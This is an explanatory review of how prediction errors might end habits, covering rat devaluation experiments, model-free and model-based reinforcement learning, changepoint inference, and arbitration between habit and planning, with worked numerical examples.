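# Prediction errors as triggers for abandoning habits, in brains and in learning machines

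## What is a habit, and how could a prediction error end one?

In experimental psychology, a habit is a learned response that a situation triggers and that a person or animal performs without regard to the current value of its outcome. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv give the example of a driver who has recently moved house and may turn toward the old address while talking to a friend on the way home from work. The driver knows where home is, but the familiar junction triggers the turn because for years that turn led home. With more attention to spare, the same driver would plan the new route. That would be a goal-directed action, which someone performs because they expect its outcome and currently want it.

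Habits are useful because automatic routines presumably leave working memory free for other things, as Bouton (2021) points out in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. But a habitual response runs regardless of its outcome, so something else has to signal when that outcome is no longer worth having. One long-standing proposal is that prediction errors, the mismatches between what a brain or machine predicted and what then happened, provide this signal. A large enough error would interrupt the routine and shift control to slower processes that take outcomes into account. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor whose usual path across campus is blocked. When he meets the barrier, he overrides the habit and finds another way into the building.

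### The devaluation test

A rat that presses a lever for food looks much the same whether it presses because it expects and wants food or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. Experimenters distinguish the two with outcome devaluation. They make the outcome unwanted, then test whether the response declines, without delivering the outcome during the test.

A hungry rat is first placed in a Skinner box, a small chamber with a lever and a food tray, where it learns that pressing the lever produces pellets. On a common schedule, the rat gets a pellet for its first press after an unpredictable wait that averages 30 seconds. The experimenter then gives the rat free pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, and the rat acquires an aversion to the pellets' taste. In Bouton's version of the design, control rats get the same pellets and drug on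 separate days, so they don't connect the illness to the food. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever and counts presses while giving no food, a condition known as extinction. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, a study in rats, describes a typical timetable. The rats had three days of 40 free food deliveries, with an injection at the end of each day's session. They then had a 10-minute test without food and, a day later, a 15-minute session in which pressing produced food again.

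The test is informative because the rat has learned on separate occasions that pressing the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now repulsive. It has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked, so if it presses less than the controls, it must have combined the two facts, and its pressing was goal-directed. If it presses just as much, the pressing was a habit, even though the rat would refuse a pellet if offered one. The experimenter must withhold the food, because a rat that received pellets could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty. The missing food may also surprise the rat, but both groups experience the same omission.

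The later session with food confirms that the aversion took hold, and its results can differ from those of the earlier extinction test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion pressed as much as controls during extinction and still chose the lever that went with the current signal. Once pressing delivered pellets again, they pressed less than the controls.

In 1981, Adams and Dickinson controlled for the possibility that illness merely puts a rat off food in general, or off the box. They used two foods, one that rats earned by pressing and another that arrived whatever the rats did. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free one. According to *A theory of actions and habits* (2019), this should happen if rats' knowledge that pressing causes a particular pellet to arrive guides their pressing. The effect can also occur without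 illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after filling up for 45 minutes on the flavour of liquid food they had earned than after filling up on a different flavour.

More training tends to turn actions into habits, and Thrailkill and Bouton (2014) start from this pattern in *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits*. Bouton estimates that about 360 rewarded lever presses can be enough. But no number of repetitions defines a habit. When his laboratory let rats earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. One animal can also have both habitual and goal-directed actions. Drummond and Niv describe rats that had learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When tested after they were no longer hungry, the rats kept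 pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less.

According to Wood and colleagues, Kruglanski and Szumowska reject this division and hold that specific goals drive all human action, including habits. Devaluation experiments cannot fully rule this out, because a person who keeps acting after one outcome loses its value may be pursuing another goal that the experimenter did not devalue.

### Stored values and worked-out consequences

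Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from reward, distinguishes two ways for an agent to arrive at a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. Under model-free control, the agent chooses by stored action values that it has learned from past reward, without predicting specific consequences. Under model-based control, it uses a learned model of the world to work out the consequences of its actions. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that a model-free controller produces habits and a model-based one produces goal-directed actions.

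Their simplified lever task shows why the pairing is attractive. Pressing the lever delivers food to the tray, and going to the tray gets the food, which is worth 1. After enough training, both controllers value the press at about 1. Now suppose that lithium chloride reduces the worth of the food to 0. The model-based controller recalculates the value of pressing by following the chain from press to delivery to eating, so it lowers that value before the rat touches the lever again. The model-free controller stores only the value of pressing in that box, with no link to the pellets it came from, so the value doesn't change until the rat presses and gets the devalued food. Drummond and Niv make the same point with a closed road. An agent with a model can replan as soon as it learns of the closure, while stored values change only after the agent has reached the closed road.

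Planning takes time and memory, and its errors build up with each step it looks ahead, so a brain has reason to keep both controllers. It might divide control between them by comparing how uncertain their estimates are, but that is a separate part of the theory.

The mapping remains a hypothesis, supported by simulations and by lesions in rats. The simulations, by Daw and colleagues, reproduce the shift from sensitivity to insensitivity as training lengthens. In the lesion studies, damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, leaves heavily trained pressing sensitive to devaluation, while damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, makes even moderately trained pressing insensitive. This is good evidence for two separable circuits, but much weaker evidence that the habit circuit stores values, because Thorndike's older idea predicts the same result in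 the devaluation test. He proposed that reward strengthens a bond between stimulus and response, and that bond contains no estimate of reward.

*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) offers a different account, in which practice joins single acts into a sequence that the animal selects and runs as one unit. A planner that chooses among whole sequences can overlook a change in the value of something inside one of them. This kind of hierarchical controller evaluates a sequence when the sequence ends, whereas a model-free controller evaluates each step, so a mishap halfway through might produce a prediction error in the model-free controller but not in the hierarchical one.

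### Three measures of a mismatch

"Prediction error" refers to several quantities, which can have different values for the same event. *States versus Rewards* (Gläscher, Daw and colleagues, 2010) used two of them to model people making two left-or-right choices that ended in a payment of 0, 10 or 25 cents. The researchers rescaled these payments to 0, 0.4 and 1.

The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received, plus the value of what follows, and the value that the agent had predicted:

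RPE = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of taking action a in situation s, r is the reward that follows, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is the discount on later reward, which Gläscher and colleagues set to 1. Suppose a person's final choice has a stored value of 0.6 and pays 10 cents, which counts as a reward of 0.4. No further choice follows, so the error is 0.4 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.2. The learner changes the stored value by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.2, which best fitted the participants, the stored value falls from 0.6 to 0.56.

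The state prediction error ignores payment and measures how far the situation that followed an action was not the one the model predicted:

SPE = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

T is the probability the model assigned to reaching s′. Each first choice in the task led to one of two pictures, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If a person has learned these probabilities and then sees the less likely picture, the state prediction error is 0.7. At the fitted learning rate of 0.21, the model then raises that picture's probability from 0.30 to about 0.45 and lowers the other's from 0.70 to about 0.55.

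Surprise, in the technical sense, is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the agent's current beliefs:

surprise = −log₂ p

The less likely picture has a surprise of −log₂ 0.3, or about 1.7 bits. Surprise and state prediction error rank simple events in the same order but scale them very differently, so a threshold that works well for one may be useless for the other. When an event's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the state prediction error rises only from 0.9 to 0.999, while surprise triples from 3.3 to 10 bits.

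Only the reward prediction error has a sign, so only it shows whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. If a detour takes the agent through an unfamiliar street to an equally good destination, it may produce a large state prediction error but no reward prediction error. Gläscher and colleagues used this difference to study the two errors separately. In a first session of 80 trials, participants pressed the buttons they were told to press and earned nothing, so reward prediction errors stayed at zero, but participants could still learn the layout from state prediction errors. The researchers then explained what each final picture would pay. On the first free choice, 13 of 18 participants took the better option. That result is barely significant by the usual statistical threshold, but a further analysis supports it. A model that learned from each person's actual sequence of trials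 in the first session explained their later choices better than 99.6 per cent of models that learned from shuffled sequences.

### From mismatch to a change of control

According to the proposal that errors end habits, some process predicts what should come next while the routine runs. The error is the difference between that prediction and what the senses report. It shifts control of behaviour from the habit to an outcome-sensitive process, which selects the next action.

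A habit can involve predictions even though it is insensitive to the present value of its outcome. A model-free controller predicts how much reward will arrive, so it can detect a missing pellet, but not a swap between two foods of equal value. Detecting the swap requires a model that keeps predicting outcomes while the habit controls behavior. Daw and colleagues' scheme allows for this because the model-based and model-free controllers run in parallel, and the theory concerns which of them determines the action.

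A system that compares predictions with observations would stop the professor promptly, because the barrier contradicts the prediction of an open path. The same system could let the driver go all the way to the old front door. After turning toward the old address, the driver sees the expected street, trees and house, so every prediction that belongs to the routine comes true, even though the driver wanted to be somewhere else. To catch the slip earlier, the system has to include the goal in the comparison.

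Older theories contain both sorts of comparison. In the 1950s the Soviet neurophysiologist Eugene Sokolov studied the orienting reflex, a shift of attention toward something new, accompanied by changes in heart rate and skin conductance. The reflex fades as a stimulus repeats. Sokolov proposed that the nervous system builds a model of the repeated stimulus and that the reflex returns when the input doesn't match the model. Making a familiar tone quieter could bring the reflex back, which a simple reaction to strong stimulation would not explain.

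In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), Miller, Galanter and Pribram instead proposed a unit of behavior that compares the world with a goal, which they called test-operate-test-exit. A person driving in a nail, for example, checks whether the head is flush, hammers if it is not, checks again, and stops when it is. A mismatch keeps the routine going and a match ends it, which is the reverse of what the interruption proposal needs.

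The idea of a handover of control came from Norman and Shallice, in *Attention to Action* (1986). They described well-learned routines that compete for control when familiar cues trigger them, and a supervisory attentional system that strengthens or weakens these routines but produces no movement itself. They thought that people need this supervision to plan, to troubleshoot, to handle novel or dangerous situations, and to override a strong habit. This list leaves open what signal would alert the supervisory system that one of these situations had arisen.

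### What an error can do

An error signal could slowly correct stored values, shift control from one system to another, or stop the action under way. Discussions of habit often conflate these effects, although each can happen without the others.

Stored values can be corrected without a change of controller. Suppose a press has a stored value of 1, but the pellet it produces is now worth 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value drops to 0.8 after one press, 0.64 after two and about 0.33 after five. The rat presses less, but the same model-free controller selects its actions throughout. The decline in pressing in *Stimulus control of habits* once pellets returned is therefore not evidence that the rats went back to goal-directed control, because ordinary value learning would produce it.

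Conversely, control can shift from habit to goal-directed action without changing stored values or behaviour. If a rat still wants the pellet, it presses the lever whether its action is habitual or goal-directed, and only a devaluation test can distinguish the two. *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action* (Bouton, Broomer and colleagues, 2020) is therefore relevant to this shift in a way that a change in response rate alone would not be. The shift also requires goal-directed knowledge to survive after the habit forms. Bouton argues that habit learning inhibits this knowledge but doesn't erase it.

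Evidence that a prediction error stops an action would be a movement that breaks off after the mismatch but before its usual end. But an animal might freeze at an odd noise and then carry on with the same habit, with its values and controller unchanged. The professor's walk doesn't show that an error stops the action, because a barrier stops people whether or not their brains compute an error. A fairer test would change something while leaving the old action physically possible.

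The same caution applies to brain recordings. Gläscher and colleagues found activity in the intraparietal sulcus and the lateral prefrontal cortex, two regions of the cerebral cortex, that rose and fell with the state prediction error. Their model uses that error only to update the probabilities of which state follows which. The activity was already present in the first session, when the researchers dictated every button press and the participants had no habit to abandon and no choices to make. The finding supports a role for the signal in learning. Testing whether a similar signal can take control away from a habit, or halt a movement in progress, would require experiments in which the error occurs while participants are carrying out a habit.

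## How does an agent tell a change in the world from noise?

In training, pellets usually come only after unpredictable waits, so many of a rat's presses produce nothing. A rat that dropped the habit at the first unrewarded press would drop it within seconds of starting. But if the lever had delivered a pellet on every press for weeks, one unrewarded press would be a good reason to stop and look around.

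How strongly a prediction error suggests that the world has changed depends on how variable outcomes were before, how often the rules change, and whether surprising events tend to last. The size of the error isn't enough on its own. A slot machine produces a large error whenever it pays out, even though nothing about the machine has changed. If a clock that has kept perfect time for years is now five minutes slow, the error is small, but something is probably wrong with the clock.

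### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is unreliability that the agent already knows about. Someone who knows that a vending machine jams one time in five isn't astonished when it jams. Unexpected uncertainty arises when an observation violates expectations in a way that known unreliability can't easily explain, which suggests that the situation has changed. Yu and Dayan proposed that the brain signals expected uncertainty with acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty with noradrenaline. The more unreliability an agent expects, the more extreme an observation has to be to suggest a change. Later studies used "unexpected uncertainty" to mean the probability, given the latest outcome, that a changepoint has just occurred. This probability also appears in *Catecholaminergic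 Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*.

At a changepoint, the rules that generate observations change and stay changed. An oddball is a surprising observation after which the old rules still hold. Li, Marble and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, give the example of a familiar restaurant where the food tastes wrong because the regular chef is ill. If the chef returns the next day, the bad meal was an oddball, and a regular customer has no reason to think less of the restaurant. If the chef had instead left for good, it would have been a changepoint. In both cases the kitchen is different that evening, and the customer might sensibly order something else. An oddball can therefore justify interrupting a routine once without justifying a lasting change to it.

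How readily an agent should infer a changepoint depends on the hazard rate, the probability at each step that one occurs. Filipowicz, Glaze and colleagues (2020), in *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating*, asked 78 people to predict whether the next tone would come from the left or the right. The source of the tones switched sides with a probability of 0.01, 0.30 or 0.99 per trial, depending on the block, and 20 per cent of tones came from the side opposite the source. Suppose a listener is sure that the source was on the left and then hears a tone on the right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source has moved is about 4 per cent at the lowest hazard rate, 63 per cent at the middle one and over 99 per cent at the highest, where a tone on the left would be more surprising. People's behaviour roughly followed this pattern. At the lowest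 hazard rate they tended to treat a real move as a stray tone and changed their predictions over several trials, whereas at 0.30 they switched sooner.

### A worked example

Suppose a routine pays off with probability 0.8 before a lasting change and 0.2 after it. The hazard rate is 0.02. The agent knows all three numbers and starts out certain that nothing has changed.

Before each attempt, the agent has to allow for a change since the last one. If c is its current probability that the change has happened, the probability just before the next outcome is

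q = c + 0.02(1 − c)

A failure has a probability of 0.8 if the routine has changed and 0.2 if it hasn't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a change after a failure:

c′ = 0.8q / [0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)]

At the start c is 0, so q is 0.02, and the first failure raises the probability of a change to 0.016/0.212, or about 7.5 per cent. Among 1,000 such agents, the routine has changed for 20, and 16 of them see a failure. The routine hasn't changed for the other 980, but 196 of them see a failure anyway. Only 16 of the 212 failures therefore come from a change.

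Before the second attempt, q is about 0.094, and a second failure raises the probability of a change to 29 per cent. A third raises it to 64 per cent and a fourth to 88 per cent. Each failure multiplies the odds of a change by four, because failures are four times as likely after the change as before it, and each success divides the odds by four. If the fourth attempt succeeds instead, the probability falls from 64 to 31 per cent.

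Now suppose that the original routine paid off with probability 0.99 and everything else is the same. Among the 1,000 agents, the 980 with an unchanged routine see about 10 failures in total, while the 20 with a changed
routine still see 16. After a single failure, the probability that the routine has changed is now 62 per cent, almost as high as it was after three failures in a row before.

A failure is more informative when the routine is more reliable, but the reward prediction error hardly reflects this. If the routine's stored value equals its reward rate, a failure produces an error of −0.8 when the routine works 80% of the time and −0.99 when it works 99% of the time. Surprise distinguishes the two cases better, rising from 2.3 bits to 6.6, but it measures only how badly the old belief fits. A rare failure is no evidence of a change if failures would be just as rare afterwards, so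 the agent has to compare how well a change and no change would each explain the failure.

An agent should therefore abandon a dependable routine after fewer failures than an unreliable one. Animals behave similarly. Rats that earned food on only some lever presses keep pressing longer after the food stops than rats that earned it on every press. This long-established result is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

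### How much to learn from one error

The worked example has only two possible payoff rates. Often the new value could be anywhere within a range, so the agent has to decide how far to move its estimate as well as whether to move it. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* uses a fictional stock whose price varies around $10 until, perhaps after a court case, it starts to vary around $20. A trader who shifts their estimate by a tenth of each error smooths out the daily noise, but is still more than $4 too low after eight days at the new price. A trader who shifts it by nine-tenths catches up at once, but their estimate then moves with every daily fluctuation. No fixed learning rate is good at both smoothing out noise and catching up after a change.

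Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating*, proposed a rule in which the learning rate changes with each observation:

new estimate = old estimate + α × prediction error

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Ω is the probability that a changepoint has just occurred. Like the probability in the worked example, it comes from Bayes' rule:

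Ω = UH / [UH + N(1 − H)]

H is the hazard rate. U is the outcome's probability density if a changepoint has just moved the average to a random place in the range, and N is the outcome's density under the agent's current prediction. When Ω is close to 1, so is α, and the agent discards its old estimate and starts again from the latest outcome.

τ is relative uncertainty, the share of the agent's uncertainty about the next outcome that comes from not knowing the true average, as opposed to the scatter of outcomes around it. Just after a changepoint the agent has one relevant observation, so its estimate is about as uncertain as a single outcome and τ is about a half. With a second observation it drops to about a third. Learning therefore stays fast for a few trials after a change and then slows. The rule is approximate because an exact solution would keep a separate estimate for every possible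 date of the last changepoint.

The rule suits a world in which surprising outcomes signal lasting changes. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, derived the counterpart for a world in which they are oddballs:

α = τ − Ωτ

Here Ω is the probability that the latest outcome was an oddball. An oddball contains no information about later outcomes, so a higher Ω lowers the learning rate.

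To compare the rules, suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 300, ordinary prediction errors have a standard deviation of 25, and τ is 0.1. A rare event, either a changepoint or an oddball, happens on one trial in ten and can put the outcome anywhere in the range.

| Prediction error | Probability of a rare event | Shift in estimate if rare events are changepoints | Shift in estimate if rare events are oddballs |
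|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4% | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 15% | 12 | 4.3 |
| 75 | 68% | 53 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 99% | 99 | 0.1 |

Small errors have similar effects in both worlds, but an error of 100 moves the estimate almost all the way to the new outcome in one world and hardly at all in the other.

Nassar and colleagues tested whether people make this distinction. Their 39 participants placed a shield on a circle to block balls from a hidden cannon. In changepoint blocks, the cannon kept the same aim from trial to trial, with a 14 per cent chance of re-aiming at random on each one. In oddball blocks, its aim drifted slightly from trial to trial, and 14 per cent of balls landed at random points on the circle. Surprising outcomes led participants to move the shield by a larger share of the error in changepoint blocks and a smaller share in oddball blocks. The researchers also looked for an effect of surprise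 that was the same in both kinds of block, but could not distinguish it from zero.

The experimenters told participants which kind of block they were in and let them watch a visible cannon beforehand, so the result shows that people can use such knowledge, but not whether they could have worked it out themselves. A ball's position also gives more information than the success or failure of a routine. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, 96 people tracked both magnitudes and probabilities through unannounced changes. Their estimates correlated with the optimal ones at 0.96 for magnitudes and 0.80 for probabilities, and they adjusted their learning rates after changepoints in both tasks, though in different ways.

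### Waiting for the next observation

Outside the laboratory, an agent isn't told whether a surprising observation is a changepoint or an oddball. Shinohara, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference*, mixed changepoints and oddballs (which they call outliers) in one sequence. In their simulated task, an agent estimates an average between 0 and 100 from observations that scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. Changepoints and oddballs are equally common, and both produce an observation from anywhere in the range, so they look identical when they occur. Later observations cluster around the new value after a changepoint and return to the old one after an oddball.

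Suppose that an agent's estimate is 50, with a variance of 10, and that changepoints and oddballs each occur on 1 per cent of trials. The next observation is 90. A Bayesian agent that knows these rates would assign a probability of 44 per cent to a changepoint, 44 per cent to an oddball and about 11 per cent to ordinary noise. Averaging over the three possibilities moves its estimate to about 68. This is a reasonable compromise for keeping the average squared error down, but the true value is probably near 50 or near 90, and an agent that must choose between two actions, such as a driver choosing between two roads, can't average them.

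Shinohara and colleagues propose that the agent suspend judgement about the cause until it has seen more. Their learning rate is

K = P / [P + (1 − β)R]

where P is the variance of the agent's belief about the average, R is the variance it assigns to observation noise, and β, between 0 and 1, controls how far the agent loosens its existing predictions. When β is 0 the agent does ordinary Bayesian updating, and as β approaches 1 so does the learning rate.

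A squared error larger than P + R produces a positive β, but the agent waits for the next observation before deciding whether to use it. It then computes two updates, one with the stored β and one without, and keeps whichever makes that observation less surprising. If it keeps β, it also assumes that later observations are noisier, in proportion to the extra uncertainty in its belief about the average. This is meant to stop the agent from favouring either a change in the world or a faulty observation as the explanation.

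In the example, the observation of 90 moves the estimate only to about 54 and produces a β of about 0.96. If the next observation is 88, the agent keeps β and its learning rate rises from 0.08 to 0.67, which moves the estimate to 77. If the next observation is 52, the agent discards β and the estimate stays close to 54.

The simulations consisted of 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps each. With changepoints and oddballs at a rate of 1 per cent each, the agent kept the stored β on the next step 66 per cent of the time after a changepoint and 12 per cent of the time after an oddball. Its learning rates for the two kinds of event differed most at that step. For a standard adaptive filter, which adjusts its assumed rate of drift from recent errors, the difference didn't peak until the fourth step, even at the filter's fastest setting. No setting of that filter beat the new method at both tracking changepoints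 and staying steady after oddballs.

The Bayesian agent that knew the true event rates was less steady after oddballs than the new method but tracked changepoints better, and its overall error was lower at all three event rates that Shinohara and colleagues tried. Waiting makes an agent less accurate when a real change happens, so it adds more error when changes are frequent. With changepoints and oddballs at 5 per cent each, some settings of the simpler methods also had lower overall error than the new method. The new method looks most useful where events are rare and the agent doesn't know how rare. The simulations always made changepoints and oddballs equally common, and no experiment has yet tested whether people or animals defer judgement in this way.

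### What the agent has to assume

All these calculations depend on assumptions about the world. The hazard rate is the hardest assumption to check, because rare changes provide few examples. In the worked example, an agent that assumed a hazard rate of 0.001 instead of 0.02 would need five failures in a row, not three, to judge a change more likely than not. At 0.2, any single failure would raise the probability of a change to at least 50 per cent, and the agent would keep doubting a routine that was working normally.

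An agent can learn the hazard rate along with the other quantities it estimates. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010), in *A delta-rule approximation to Bayesian inference in change-point problems*, describe a hierarchical model that works when the frequency of changepoints is unknown. But in the experiment with tones, Filipowicz and colleagues found that people who adjusted well to real changes in the hazard rate also made more variable choices.

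People's assumed hazard rate can also depend on where their evidence comes from. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* tested the same people in two closely matched conditions, where they inferred a hidden state either from the outcomes of their own actions or from cues. The best-fitting hazard rate was lower for outcomes, so people behaved as though the world changed less often in that condition. Evidence about a habit comes largely from the outcomes of one's own actions, so the same tendency could make people slow to notice that a habit no longer suits their situation.

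An agent that misjudges the noise can also misjudge whether the world has changed. Suppose it thinks its routine succeeds 99 per cent of the time when the true figure is 80. One attempt in five fails without any change, yet the agent puts the probability of a change at 62 per cent after the first failure. If it instead overestimates the noise, it gives too little weight to a failure that should have made it suspect a change. The method of Shinohara and colleagues needs no event rates, but it doesn't avoid this problem, because in the simulations the agent started with the true noise level.

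The agent also needs to consider the right possibilities. Suppose a change leaves the routine succeeding half the time, but the agent considers only success rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Both hypotheses are now false, and the agent's estimated probability of a change rises and falls with chance runs of successes and failures. A reward that declines slightly every day may never produce an error large enough to suggest a changepoint, so the agent needs a steady learning rate to track it.

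An agent that allows for oddballs but not for changepoints is in the worst position, because it learns least from the observations that most clearly show its habit is out of date. In the table, an error of 100 moves this agent's estimate by 0.1. If the true value has changed, the next outcome is just as surprising, and the agent dismisses that one too.

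## How do prediction errors shift control between habit and planning?

When an agent suspects its world has changed, it can still act from habit, using stored values, or it can plan if it has a model of the world. Arbitration is the process that decides how much control each system gets. Theories differ over whether the agent compares the two systems' uncertainty, compares the size of their recent errors, or weighs the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes. This difference matters for the idea that errors end habits, because the same surprise can favour planning in one theory and habit in another.

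### Comparing uncertainty

In the theory of Daw and colleagues, each controller estimates an action's value, meaning its average payoff, as a probability distribution. The variance of this distribution measures the controller's uncertainty about the average, not how much individual payoffs vary around it. For each action, the agent uses only the estimate with the smaller variance.

Early in training the planner is more certain, because it makes better use of scarce data. Once a rat has found food in the tray, a planner can immediately raise the value of every action that leads there. A model-free controller learns the value of pressing the lever from the stored value of the next step, so it needs several trials before the food raises the value of pressing. Both controllers become more certain with training, but never completely, because they give less weight to old trials in case the task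 has changed. But the planner's errors build up with each step of its search. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so after enough training the model-free estimate of its value has the smaller variance, and the model-free controller takes control.

The same reasoning explains two exceptions. The first is tray entry, which is only one step from the food, so the planner should stay in control and the action should remain sensitive to devaluation. The evidence for this in rats is thin. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was significant only when the analysis pooled control rats with two groups that had brain lesions. The evidence is better for the second exception, in which rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain goal-directed even after extensive training. In the simulations, adding a second action leaves less recent data about each one,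 which hurts the stored values more than the planner.

So far, this describes the effect of total experience, not how a controller should react to a single surprise. Suppose a controller estimates how often pressing a lever delivers a pellet, and starts out treating every rate as equally likely. After 20 rewarded presses, the variance of its estimate is 0.0019, and one failure raises it to 0.0033. But if only 10 of the 20 presses had been rewarded, another failure would slightly lower the variance, from 0.0109 to 0.0104, because each new outcome adds information. Whether a missing pellet makes the controller more or less certain therefore depends on the outcomes that came before it.

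Daw and colleagues predict that unexpected changes in a task will favour planning, because such changes leave the agent with less relevant data. But the agent has to recognise that its old data are out of date, which is the changepoint problem again.

### Comparing recent errors

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, proposed a rule that responds directly to errors. The rule uses each system's recent prediction errors to estimate how far its predictions can be trusted. This estimate, called the system's reliability, replaces a full probability distribution and takes much less computation. That matters because an arbitrator that needed a lot of computation would cancel out the computation saved by having habits.

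Ding (2025), in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, sets out the equations. The model-free system keeps a running average, E, of the size of its reward prediction errors:

new E = old E + η(|RPE| − old E)

model-free reliability = (RPE_max − E) / RPE_max

Here η is a learning rate and RPE_max is the largest error so far. Suppose E is 0.1, RPE_max is 1 and η is 0.2, so reliability is 0.9. An error of 0.8 raises E to 0.24 and lowers reliability to 0.76. The rule ignores the sign of the error, so an unexpectedly good outcome lowers reliability as much as an unexpectedly bad one.

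The reliability of the model-based system depends on state prediction errors. The system treats any error below a set tolerance as zero. Ding calculates reliability from the mean and variance of a Bayesian estimate, but with only two classes of transition the variance cancels out, leaving

model-based reliability = (1 + n₀) / (2 + n)

where n is the number of transitions and n₀ is how many of them the model predicted to within the tolerance. If it predicted 8 out of 10, its reliability is 0.75. If it predicted 5, its reliability is 0.5.

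The two reliabilities then control the flow of influence between the systems. Let P be the weight on planning, so that 1 − P is the weight on habit. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, restate the rule as

change in P = u(1 − P) − vP

u = A / [1 + exp(B × model-free reliability)]

where u is the rate of transition towards planning, v is the rate towards habit, and A and B are constants that the researchers fit to each person's choices. The rate v depends on model-based reliability in a similar way. Reward errors therefore raise u, and state errors raise v. If both rates stay constant, P settles at u/(u + v). The agent values each action at P times its planned value plus 1 − P times its stored value. The model also has a built-in bias towards habit when the reliabilities are equal, to reflect the effort of planning.

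If u is 0.1 and v is 0.3, planning settles at a weight of 0.25. The table shows what happens if errors then change the rates.

| Recent errors | u | v | Weight on planning after one trial | Weight on planning if the rates persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few of either kind | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Large reward errors | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.57 |
| Large state errors | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.14 |
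| Both | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

These weights matter when the two systems disagree. Say a driver's stored values are 1 for the turn towards the old house and 0 for the turn towards the new one, and the planned values are reversed. With a weight of 0.25 on planning, the old turn has a combined value of 0.75 and the new one 0.25. One trial with large reward errors changes these values to 0.525 and 0.475, so the old turn is still ahead. If the errors continue, the weight on planning reaches 0.54 on the second trial and the new turn overtakes. If u instead drops back to 0.1 after the first trial, the weight falls to about 0.39 and the old turn stays ahead.

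The table also shows that some surprises strengthen habitual control. When the professor meets the barrier on his way across campus, his model of the campus makes a large state prediction error. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, this error shifts control towards habit just when he needs a new route. The shift may be small, since one bad prediction after many good ones hardly changes the model's reliability, and the delay may also produce a reward prediction error that shifts control towards planning. So under this rule, a mismatch shifts control towards planning only if it is a reward prediction error.

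Treating state errors this way makes sense because a planner that doesn't know where its actions lead will make bad plans, and stored values from past reward may be a better guide. This reasoning is most convincing when the environment stays unpredictable. But if one look at the barrier is enough to correct the professor's model, the error is a poor predictor of how good his next plan will be.

The rule also lowers a planner's reliability when outcomes are random, even if the planner has learned their probabilities. Suppose the tolerance for state errors is 0.3, and an action leads to one place with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. A planner that has learned these probabilities has an error of only 0.1 on nine transitions out of ten, so its reliability over ten typical transitions is 0.83. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, a planner that has learned them perfectly has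 an error of 0.5 every time, and its reliability is 0.08. Under Daw and colleagues' theory, extensive experience would leave the planner's estimates of the probabilities about equally certain in both cases. Lee and colleagues' version requires less computation, but it doesn't separate expected from unexpected uncertainty.

The rule can also explain how habits form. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) applied it to an experiment in which rats learned to run from one arm of a cross-shaped maze to food in another. When the rats later started from the opposite arm, most of those tested early in training went to the place where the food had been. After more training, most made the same turn as before and ended up in the wrong arm. In the simulation, reward prediction errors shrank with training, which made the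 model-free system more reliable until it controlled behaviour. A bias towards this system, which needs less computation, contributed to the shift. The explanation requires habits to contain predictions of reward, because a simple link between stimulus and response would produce no reward prediction errors to average.

### Testing the reliability rule in people

Lee and colleagues tested their model on a task where people made two choices in a row to reach coloured tokens worth money. In some periods every token kept its value, while in others only one colour was worth anything, and that colour could change. This made stored values a poor guide and reward prediction errors larger. The researchers also varied how predictably each choice led to the next situation, using probabilities of either 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.5. According to Ding, people's choices looked more like planning when only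 one colour counted and when the next situation was more predictable, as the model predicts.

The first of these results is less direct than it seems. *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used a version of the task with 15 people in which a coloured box on the screen showed which token counted on each trial. The box gave participants an obvious reason to plan, whether or not their brains had kept a record of past reward errors. The effect of unpredictable transitions is harder to explain this way, because the researchers didn't tell participants the probabilities.

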